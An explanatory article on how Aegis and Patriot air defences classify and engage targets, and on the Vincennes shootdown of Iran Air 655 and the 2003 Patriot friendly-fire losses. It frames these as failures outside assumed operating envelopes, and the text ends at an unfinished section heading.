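# The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes: automated air defences outside their assumed operating conditions

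## How Aegis and Patriot choose targets, and what an operating envelope is

Aegis and Patriot are American air-defence systems. Each combines a radar, computers, operators' consoles and guided missiles, so that a crew can find aircraft and missiles at long range and shoot them down. Aegis is installed on warships, while Patriot is used on land in batteries, each made up of a radar, a control station and a set of launchers. The US Army has used Patriot since the early 1980s.

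On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Armed forces call this kind of friendly fire fratricide.

One possible explanation for both disasters is that the crews were using their weapons outside the operating envelope, the conditions the weapons were built, tested and approved for. Judging that explanation requires knowing which tasks were automated and which were left to people, because the conditions that make a computer's rule fail may differ from those that lead a hurried officer to make a mistake.

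### From radar echo to launch

Any air-defence crew has to detect an object, classify it, identify it, rank it against other threats, decide whether to fire, and launch. Computers can do some or all of this work. In Aegis and Patriot, they followed rules that engineers had written in advance, which tested properties such as an object's speed, altitude and path of descent. Neither system contained a learned model, a program that derives its rules from examples.

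Both systems detect objects automatically. A phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, picks up an object's echo, and the computer opens a track, which is a running record of that object's number, position, course, speed and height. Patriot's single radar does work that other systems of its day split among nine. Aegis also sends its tracks to other ships automatically.

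The two systems differ most in classification, which means working out what type of object a track represents, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to infer an aircraft's type from the airfield it had left, its speed and height, its radio replies, any signals from its radar, and the airline timetable.

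Patriot's computers classify objects by calculating each one's height, speed and trajectory to distinguish planes from missiles and one type of missile from another, according to *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005). Two types of missile matter for the 2003 shootdowns. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc, so a computer can predict where it will land. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so its target is the Patriot battery itself.

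Identification means determining whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A crew may correctly classify an aircraft as a fighter and still not know which side is flying it. But classifying an object as a missile falling on the battery also identifies it as hostile, since no friendly force would have aimed a missile there. A friendly aircraft misclassified as such a missile is therefore also misidentified as hostile.

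On Aegis, operators chose each track's identity and could attach a label of up to 24 characters to its symbol on the large displays the captain used. Changes in height appeared only on a smaller readout at each console. Patriot could assign identities automatically or leave them to the crew. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT student project based on open sources, describes a tactical control officer who identifies the track and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant who helps with the track and fires the missile. Their screen showed friends in green, unknowns in amber and enemies in red. When a track stayed unknown, they could call up its flight history or, if the link worked, ask others, such as the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft.

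Computers then do much of the work of ranking threats. A US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the factors as the object's position relative to the defended zone, its identity, and its course, speed and height. The specification also covers "doctrine", the rules a crew enters beforehand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. It applies to Navy combat systems in general, but the 1988 investigators also checked which doctrine the Vincennes crew had entered and switched on. For a ballistic missile, the Patriot screen also showed operators the predicted impact area as an ellipse. Because identity affects the ranking, misidentifying a harmless track can move it up the list.

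The firing decision falls under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. On the Vincennes, people carried out every step of that decision. The officer coordinating air defence gave a spoken order to take the target, the missile supervisor pressed a "firing authorize" button, and the captain turned a key. On Patriot, the engagement mode determined how much people did.

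After launch, the process is again mostly automated. The older Patriot interceptor, PAC-2, explodes near its target, while the newer PAC-3 has to hit it. As the PAC-3 closes in, it switches to its own seeker and steers towards whatever the seeker finds, which may not be the object on the crew's screen. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but only in the seconds before it reaches its target.

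### IFF, and why silence proves little

Both crews relied on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) to identify aircraft. A transmitter on the ship or at the battery sends a coded radio signal in one of several modes, and a transponder in the aircraft returns a coded reply.

| Mode | Who uses it | What a reply is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military aircraft | Suggests a military aircraft, of either side |
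| 2 | Military aircraft; the crew cannot select the code in flight | Suggests a military aircraft, and sometimes its type, if intelligence has linked the code to one |
| 3 | Civil and military aircraft | Little, since any aircraft can send it; air traffic controllers use the code to follow a flight |
| 4 | Military aircraft, encrypted | Strong evidence of a friend, since an enemy should not hold the key |

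A correct Mode 4 reply indicates that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret. A friendly aircraft may have a faulty transponder or the wrong key. Airliners carry no Mode 4 equipment, so they never reply, and neither do enemy aircraft. A missing reply therefore doesn't help a crew tell an airliner from an attacker. How much it should alarm them depends on how many airliners and friendly aircraft unable to reply are flying that day.

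Replies can also mislead. U.S. Department of Defense investigators called Mode 3 the least reliable mode because every aircraft can send it. They noted that Iranian military aircraft had used Modes 1, 2 and 3 and had at times followed commercial air routes, and that airliners had changed modes and codes while crossing the Gulf. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had sent no replies. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* notes that Iranian military aircraft sent both Mode 2 and Mode 3, so a civil code did not rule out a fighter.

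An IFF reply also has to be matched to the right aircraft. The main Aegis computers matched replies with tracks, but operators had a separate IFF readout that sometimes showed replies that did not belong to any track in the system. A code on that readout showed that some transponder had answered, and the operator had to work out which one.

Spoken challenges have a similar weakness. A ship can call an unknown aircraft on the military and civil distress frequencies and ask it to turn away. The 1988 investigators conceded that nobody can know whether a particular aircraft has heard the call unless it replies or turns.

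### Semi-automatic, automatic and autonomous

Patriot can engage targets in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. If a distracted crew does nothing, the system will therefore hold fire in semi-automatic mode but shoot in automatic mode.

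The argument for automatic fire is that a crew may not have time to approve each shot. Bertuccelli allowed 20 seconds to detect a missile launch, 10 to 60 for the officer's checks, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. That makes 50 to 100 seconds before an interceptor leaves, against a total flight of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. On those rough figures, a crew facing one missile has time to approve a shot. However, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back to the late 1970s, accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who had to approve each engagement. He also holds that ballistic missile engagements in general are too complex and too quick for direct human control, but he objects to the way Patriot was automated, which was nearly all or nothing. Once the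 crew had selected automatic mode, they had few points at which they could influence the computer's choices short of stopping it.

Aegis has an automatic setting too. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls it "full auto-special" in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, and he stresses that people stay aboard to supervise it and can turn it off. He was speaking of Aegis in general, and the Vincennes crew fired manually in 1988. However, one close-in gun on the ship was in an automatic mode with a "hold fire" in place, so an automatic setting and permission to shoot can be separate controls.

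"Autonomous" has two meanings in this field. Writers on weapons apply it to the machine. Hawley, for example, defines "lethal autonomy" as a system's capacity to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. Army air defenders apply it to the unit, and in autonomous battery operation a battery works without its normal link to headquarters. Either kind of autonomy can occur without the other, so a battery that has lost its link may still have an officer approve every shot. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was referring to isolation when it wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone" (quoted in MIT Technology Review).

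### The four versions of an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of stated conditions in which engineers have designed and tested a weapon to work and commanders have authorised its use. These include air traffic, the threat, the geography, connections to other units, the crew, and the time available. Designers, testers and commanders also take many conditions for granted without writing them down, and a weapon can fail just as badly when one of these assumed operating conditions no longer holds.

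People speak of "the" envelope, but a weapon has at least four, and they seldom coincide.

The designed envelope is the set of conditions the engineers had in mind. The U.S. Department of Defense concluded that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed for the open ocean. Patriot began as a defence against aircraft, but according to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there are no aircraft to confuse with missiles.

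The tested envelope is the set of conditions in which someone has tried the system, on a range or in a simulator, and recorded the result. It may be smaller than the designed envelope, and it may include conditions in which the system performed badly. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests showed Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The finding did not reach operator training or written procedures, so the crews did not know about a limit that the tests had found.

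The authorised envelope is what orders permit, and commanders can widen it without changing the machine. When Patriot entered service, the guidance was not to use its automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Hawley, its apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

The met envelope is the set of conditions on the day. Nobody chooses all of it.

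An invented case shows how the four can come apart. Imagine a gun that shoots down small drones over a port.

| Envelope | Traffic | Light and place | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Hostile drones among birds | Day or night, any coast | Live feed from air traffic control |
| Tested | One drone, no birds | Daylight, desert range | Live feed |
| Authorised | Any drone, since the police have agreed to ground theirs | Day or night, the port | Live feed or telephone |
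| Met | A police drone that took off anyway, among gulls | Dusk, the port | Telephone, and nobody answers |

The gun destroys the police drone. Its crew followed their orders, which allowed them to fire at dusk with only a telephone. The engineers had designed for birds and darkness but assumed the crew would have the live feed, and the testers had tried neither gulls nor dusk. The commander had accepted the telephone and trusted a promise from the police. The gun was "outside its envelope", but knowing that is not enough to decide whether to change the software, the test plan or the order.

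Engineers of automated driving use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which the standards body SAE International defines in its standard J3016 as the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which they have designed a driving feature. A maker might restrict a feature to dry motorways below a certain speed, and program the car to hand back control or stop when it leaves those limits. Weapons are a harder case because an opponent has good reason to look for conditions outside the design limits. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, in the text that Scharre (2023) annotates, therefore calls for confidence that a system will work against adversaries who adapt. It also calls for engagements to stay within the time and area the commander intended.

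## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

Iran Air Flight 655 was a scheduled service from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, across the Persian Gulf to Dubai. On 3 July 1988 the Airbus A300 took off 27 minutes late, climbed steadily and stayed inside its assigned airway. About seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit it at 13,500 feet. The cruiser's crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

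U.S. Department of Defense investigators sent the data tapes from the ship's computers to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Analysts recovered what the radar had measured, which IFF replies the computers had matched to each track, and which buttons most of the operators had pressed, but not the button presses at the large displays where the captain and his senior officers sat. Recorders had also captured the ship's radio traffic with aircraft and other ships. The list of recorded channels includes none of the internal voice circuits, so most of what is known about what the crew said to one another comes from their later testimony.

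### What the crew expected that morning

The United States had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, while Iran and Iraq attacked each other's shipping. At about 0330Z (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iran) on 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats near a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted thirteen. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to watch them. At 0615Z the helicopter's crew reported that one group had fired at them and that they had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. The Vincennes and the Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes told the investigators that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships.

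The ships opened fire at 0643Z, four minutes before Flight 655 took off, and the Vincennes did not stop firing until 0703Z, after the airliner had crashed into the sea. At 0650Z a round jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots to keep the after gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting. Rogers considered the boats the most immediate danger and kept his display on them. He relied on an air-warfare adviser seated to his left for information about aircraft.

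The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14, and possibly three, to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown daily patrols from there through 2 July, when USS Halsey warned one away. Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a naval battle in the same waters in April. Intelligence messages warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend, of retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, and of pilots training for suicide missions. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake.

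All this was good reason to watch for an F-14 and to suspect a link between an aircraft from Bandar Abbas and the gunboats, but it was weaker evidence that an F-14 would attack a ship. The warning of 26 June was about the threat F-14s posed to allied aircraft. Other messages reported that they had bombs or missiles for use against ships, but the U.S. Department of Defense found no record of an Iranian F-14 dropping a bomb. None of these messages could help tell a fighter from an airliner, since both used the same runway.

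### Seven minutes, as recorded and as spoken

The timeline shows the data from the tapes alongside what the crew said. In the right-hand column, the warnings and the messages to the task force commander come from recordings, and the rest comes from testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (Z) | What the ship's tapes recorded | What was said in the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
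| 0647 | Aircraft over the Bandar Abbas runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet, sending Mode 3 code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy". Several of the crew think they hear the ship's signals-intelligence team report F-14s; the team later denies it |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; the track's number changes from 4474 to 4131 | The identification supervisor looks for the flight in the airline timetable |
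| 0649 | The data link to other ships drops out for 28 seconds | First warning, on the military distress frequency, to an aircraft at 40 miles and 4,000 feet |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; Mode 3 code 6760 only | The identification supervisor reports Mode 2 code 1100 and a possible F-14. The ship reports an inbound F-14 to the task force commander |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship proposes to engage at 20 miles. The commander agrees but says to warn the aircraft first. An officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raises a hand |
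| 0652 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet; about 10,000 feet at 20 miles | A warning addresses an "Iranian F-14". At 20 miles Rogers holds fire, and the crew get permission to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet; then 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | USS Sides, a frigate nearby, gives the last warning on the civil distress frequency. Reports of falling altitude reach Rogers |
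| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet; Rogers turns the firing key | His adviser has told him that the aircraft is descending and gaining speed |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet; the first missile leaves | Another report of falling altitude |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet; the first missile hits | Several operators later remember a height of 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The missiles therefore reached the airliner 21 seconds after launch. The tapes also show that Aegis did not hurry the crew into firing. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence pressed "engage" several times before he had chosen a weapon, and each time the computer prompted him to select one. He pressed the correct button three seconds after the captain turned the key.

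### A Mode 2 reply from the wrong place

The F-14 label came from a single Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The Airbus is very unlikely to have sent that reply. Its manufacturer told the U.S. Department of Defense that it had never delivered an Airbus with Mode 2 equipment, and the tapes contain only Mode 3 code 6760 from Flight 655.

The identification supervisor took the reading from the separate IFF readout, which accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, called the range gate. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the supervisor selected its track and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen moved with the aircraft, but an operator had to move the range gate by hand. The gate stayed over the airfield as the airliner flew away, so any military aircraft parked there could have supplied the code.

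A reply from the ground would not normally have travelled that far, because the curve of the Earth hides a parked aircraft from a ship more than 40 miles away. That morning the air above the sea formed ducts, layers that trap radio waves and bend them along the surface. The Joint Electronic Warfare Center used the temperature, humidity and wind to calculate that one duct was about 78 feet deep and a second extended to about 485 feet. It concluded that the ducts greatly extended the range of the ship's radar and IFF equipment.

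Ducting and a misplaced range gate together give a physically sound explanation for the reading, but the tapes did not record it. In the first endorsement of the report, General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, called the explanation plausible but accepted that nobody could verify the source. Fogarty also mentioned an Iranian C-130 transport that was sending Mode 1 code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode 2 code 1100. The radar picked it up taking off just as the missiles left the ship, so it better explains an air controller's claim that he noted the code shortly before impact than the supervisor's report four minutes earlier. Another possible contributor was a fault in the IFF antenna. A maintenance check after the shootdown found that one of the 16 phase shifters that steer its beam gave no power. Analysts thought the fault minor, though it could have let in an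 occasional reply from one side.

The tactical information coordinator, who managed the ship's tracks and passed information about them to the senior officers, told investigators that he had checked the reading after the supervisor's report. He had queried the aircraft's transponder again and received only Mode 3. By then an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on the large display, and nobody removed the tag.

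Fogarty and Crist disagreed about where the F-14 report had started. Fogarty thought the signals-intelligence team had probably raised the first alert. Crist noted that the team denied this and that the supervisor confirmed he had made the identification. On Crist's reading, the report came from a single operator's readout, which the rest of the room took for an established fact.

### "Unknown assumed enemy"

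A task-group order required crews to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An operator applied this label to Flight 655 as it crossed the coast, before anyone had mentioned an F-14, and another operator applied it to the C-130 seven minutes later.

Under the order, the crew had to treat an airliner from Bandar Abbas as an assumed enemy until they had positive evidence to change the label, and they had little. The aircraft was too late to match the timetable, and neither its Mode 3 code nor its position in the airway could rule out a military flight. Nobody could see it at that range, and no American fighter was close enough to identify it by sight.

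The label did not authorise anyone to fire. Under the rules of engagement, a commander had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. If nobody could identify an aircraft with confidence, the decision therefore depended on how it seemed to behave. Crist said he would have the order corrected, and Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged.

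Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci used the order to play down the misidentification of the aircraft as an F-14. He argued that even without that identification, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it as a potential threat (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, 1988). Crowe made the same argument in his endorsement. If they were right, the order deserves more of the blame than the stray IFF reply, because it would have endangered an airliner even if every sensor reading had been correct.

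### A display without altitude

Rogers followed the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square. A line on each symbol showed the track's course and speed, but he had to check a small readout at his console to follow its altitude. He did not usually do so, because he thought his operators were better trained to read these readouts. A climbing airliner and a diving fighter on the same course would have looked alike on the large screens apart from any typed tag, and Flight 655's symbol was tagged "F-14".

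The display of the airway was also misleading. The airway was 20 miles wide near Bandar Abbas, but the air-warfare adviser's screen showed it as a single line, drawn slightly west of the true centre. When the missiles hit, Flight 655 was 3.35 miles west of the centreline, well within the airway. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centreline, so he took the offset as a sign that this aircraft was not an airliner. Crowe called this a peripheral point, because an attacker might choose an airway for concealment and airways covered more than half the Gulf.

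The same screens made the aircraft's course look more direct than it was. Rogers fired partly because he believed the aircraft was holding a constant bearing as its range fell, as it would if it were flying straight at the ship. The tapes show that the bearing changed from 025 degrees at 34 miles to 010 degrees at launch and 001 degrees at impact. A simple calculation from those bearings and the aircraft's recorded course suggests that it would have passed between three and four miles west of the Vincennes. An attacker would still be dangerous at that distance, but an airliner following its airway would also be expected to pass that close to a ship that had sailed into the airway.

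### Warnings that nobody could recognise as theirs

The U.S. Department of Defense timeline lists nine warnings, although the Los Angeles Times reported twelve. Five of the nine went out on the military distress frequency. In its briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf, the Navy said that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency and told crews to use the civil distress frequency instead. The Vincennes sent three of the four warnings on the civil frequency, and Sides sent the other.

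The warnings gave a course and speed, and most gave a height or a position, but each pilot in the area had to work out whether he was the one in danger. They were addressed to an "unidentified aircraft", an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard either of the last two would have had good reason to think it was meant for someone else. The final call, from Sides, came about a minute before the pilot of Flight 655 died. It described the aircraft by a Mode 3 code beginning with 67, which he could have compared with his own. Fogarty concluded that the standard wording did not clearly tell pilots which aircraft a ship was calling.

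He also thought that the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers. The Vincennes could not easily reach those controllers. American ships in the Gulf each had one VHF radio, tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour. The controllers either did not hear the warnings or did not pass them on.

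The next step in the Navy's warning procedure was also unsuited to an airliner. If radio calls failed, a ship's standing orders were to attract attention in other ways, beginning with a fire-control radar. Fighters usually carry a receiver that alerts the pilot to such a radar, but airliners normally do not, so the ship's crew were waiting for a reaction to a signal that the airliner could not detect.

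Even a pilot who understood and obeyed a warning might not be safe. On 8 June 1988 the crew of British Airways Flight 147, approaching Dubai, acknowledged repeated challenges from USS Halyburton and turned as ordered. The turn led to a near miss with another civil aircraft, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

Crowe, however, called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and respond "significantly negligent", and noted that in September 1987 the United States had told countries in the region that aircraft should monitor that frequency. This may be a fair criticism of the pilot, or of the airline that trained him. But the silence was still not good evidence of hostile intent, because the Navy had reason to expect a busy airline crew to be silent too.

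### The reports of descent

According to the tapes, Flight 655 climbed from take-off to impact. The ship's radar measured its height as 13,500 feet at impact, consistent with the 12,900 feet that the aircraft's transponder had sent just before. Sides also testified that the aircraft was climbing.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that its altitude was falling. He testified that he reported this at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The air-warfare adviser remembered hearing the reports continuously and told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

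The coordinator cannot have been reading out the correct altitude, since his own console showed it rising. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners might have taken it for the altitude. Alternatively, he might have confused the two figures on his readout. Fogarty and Crist also considered whether stress and a fixed belief that an F-14 was attacking had distorted what the coordinator perceived. None of these explanations can be confirmed, because nobody recorded the circuit.

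Several of the crew remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, and the ship's message to its superiors that afternoon gave the same height, with the aircraft descending at 445 knots. The tapes show it passing through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. The operators could have seen the figure then and later remembered it as coming before the launch, which probably explains why it appears in their testimony. This cannot explain the reports of descent that Rogers heard before he fired.

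### Track 4474 and track 4131

A popular account attributes the shootdown to a changed track number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, and the data link then replaced it with 4131. In this account, Rogers or his team asked about 4474 after another aircraft had received that number, and heard that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

The U.S. Department of Defense report confirms much of the background. At 0648Z Sides sent its own record of the airliner over the link as track 4131. The computers on the Vincennes identified 4474 and 4131 as the same aircraft and kept only 4131. At 0651Z the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. A minute later an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, and 40 seconds after that the number disappeared from the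 system.

Fogarty nevertheless concluded that no track "crossover" had happened, reasoning that two aircraft never shared track number 4131 during the engagement. That is true, but the popular story depends on the reuse of 4474, which his reasoning does not cover.

The main support for the story comes from *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Dotterway, then an Air Force captain, interviewed Rogers and used scatter plots, regression and correlation to compare the recorded ranges, altitudes and times with those witnesses remembered. She concluded that the data supported Rogers's argument about the track number and the presence of another aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. In her account, the most significant failure was that the crew did not tell the two aircraft apart.

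Some details support her explanation. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two operators remembered the target at about 445 to 450, although the airliner never exceeded 385 before it was hit. The five-second selection also came while Flight 655 was between 25 and 22 miles away, and one operator remembered the altitude starting to fall between 25 and 20 miles. But a five-second look gives only one altitude, which was then above 11,000 feet. The track number had also gone from the system before the coordinator began his series of reports inside 15 miles. Dotterway's statistics also depend on memories whose accuracy is disputed. A pattern in those memories may suggest a second aircraft, but it does not show that anyone read that aircraft's altitude to the captain.

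The mix-up therefore remains a possible cause of some early confusion, particularly because the tapes did not record what the senior officers selected on their own consoles. There is little direct evidence that it caused the final reports of descent.

### Whether the altitude error mattered

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe had the same evidence but gave the altitude error different weight. Fogarty listed the reported descent among sixteen grounds for Rogers's decision and thought the coordinator's reports could have influenced the launch. He wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. But he judged the decision prudent, given what people had told Rogers and the time available.

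Crist went further, ranking the reported descent as the most important thing Rogers had been told and writing that the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". He criticised the adviser for not looking at the readout directly in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Crist also issued an administrative censure, which according to the Los Angeles Times concerned the officer coordinating the ship's anti-aircraft systems. Crowe recommended disapproving it, and Carlucci had it withdrawn (U.S. Department of Defense).

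Crowe called the altitude reading "by far the most puzzling mistake", but doubted that it was decisive. He reasoned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked within the remaining distance, and noted Rogers's testimony that the descent was only one piece of information among many (U.S. Department of Defense). Crowe gave more weight to the gunfight, the military airfield, the closing range, the aircraft's silence and the lack of time.

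Crist and Crowe disagree partly because Crist was describing what pushed Rogers towards firing, while Crowe was asking what Rogers would have done with correct information. The sequence of events favours Crist's account. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed F-14. By the time he turned the key, he had heard that the aircraft was diving. But the range had also shrunk, and he believed he could not let an attacker come much closer than ten miles. Nobody can confidently separate those two pressures, so Crowe may still be right that correct altitude information would not have saved the airliner.

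Four of the sixteen grounds on Fogarty's list conflict with the tapes: the Mode 2 code, the descent, and the supposed turn towards the Montgomery and manoeuvre into an attack position. Most of the other twelve would have applied to any airliner that left Bandar Abbas for Dubai during that gunfight. They include the shared airfield, the unanswered warnings, the intelligence about an attack and the memory of the Stark. Correct readings would have removed the strongest evidence of an attack, but the crew would still have had many grounds for suspicion and few ways to establish that an innocent aircraft was not a threat.

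### The ICAO inquiry, Iran's account and the ship's position

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, held its own fact-finding inquiry in the second half of 1988. There was little to dispute about the flight itself. Fogarty included Iran's technical submission to ICAO among his exhibits and used it for the tower's instructions and the transponder code. ICAO's investigators found that the airline crew either were not listening to the civil distress frequency or did not realise that the warnings were for them. In March 1989 the ICAO Council deplored the loss of the airliner and attributed it to events and errors in identification.

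Iran rejected the American claim of self-defence. In May 1989 it brought a case before the International Court of Justice, arguing that the United States had violated the international conventions that protect civil aviation. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on who was responsible.

Iran and the United States disagreed about who was responsible for the gunfight. Crowe had written that Iran started the surface engagement and so bore the principal responsibility for the deaths. Iran maintained that the American ship had been in its waters. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's own report, the Vincennes "entered the territorial waters of Iran during the engagement", although two of the ship's warnings to Flight 655 had said that it was in international waters. The ship's location became a public controversy in July 1992, when *Newsweek* and ABC's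 *Nightline* accused the Navy of hiding it, and Crowe acknowledged on *Nightline* that the cruiser had been inside Iranian waters.

Fogarty's other figures are consistent with that admission. The wreckage fell about 6.5 miles east of Iran's Hengham Island, and the missiles hit the airliner about eight miles north of the ship. That puts the Vincennes roughly ten miles from the island, within the twelve-mile territorial sea that Iran claims. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers into such waters only while they remained an imminent threat. Fogarty relied on evidence that the boats had fired first and were closing on the ships, and judged that Rogers had applied the rules correctly.

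The ship's position also affected how long the crew had to identify the airliner. Crowe observed that operating close to an airfield on land removes much of the benefit of a long-range radar. At the airliner's final speed, each extra ten miles of distance would have given the crew about another minute and a half.

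## The three Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Much less evidence is public for the Patriot incidents of 2003 than for the Vincennes, where the 1988 investigators could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes. The British Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, released short findings on the Tornado and the F/A-18, but the Army's own board reports were still classified in 2007. Hawley fills some of the gaps, having read documents from those boards when he studied the crews' performance for the Army. So does Robert Riggs, a reporter for the Dallas television station KTVT, who travelled with a Patriot battalion and later described its problems in *Blue On Blue* (2004).

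American Patriot crews carried out eleven engagements during the invasion, according to Hawley. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. In the third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, and no Patriot missile was launched.

### Tornado ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March (2348Z on 22 March), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The second aircraft, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

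The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles because their main task was to protect ground troops from them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no response and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

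The RAF Board of Inquiry had the aircraft's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It listed eight contributory factors. Three concerned the aircraft and the planning of its flight: a faulty IFF system, the route home, and misleading instructions to aircrew. The other five concerned the battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures.

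Nobody knew that the Tornado's IFF had failed. Ground crew had checked its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. A British Rapier anti-aircraft unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. It concluded that the power supply had most likely failed, because investigators had learned that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the proper times, and the Board rejected the idea that he had turned the system off, by accident or on purpose.

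The power failure is an inference, and the Board asked for more research into how the equipment could fail. But other explanations, such as an overloaded transponder, fit less well. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* covers a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, which reported that transponders in earlier exercises had jammed when too many ground stations interrogated them at once. An overloaded transponder would probably still have replied some of the time, and there is no firm evidence that ZG710's replied at all.

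There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Board also judged that the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem, but the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which arcs of sky their missiles were likely to cover. The Board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if they had. Responsibility was split between an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait, who had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but the Board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

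The Board found that the Tornado crew had followed the procedures, which contradicts some early press coverage. Government Executive wrote in July 2003 that the Tornado had reportedly missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft and carried a beacon that could not communicate with the air-defence system.

### What the battery's crew lacked

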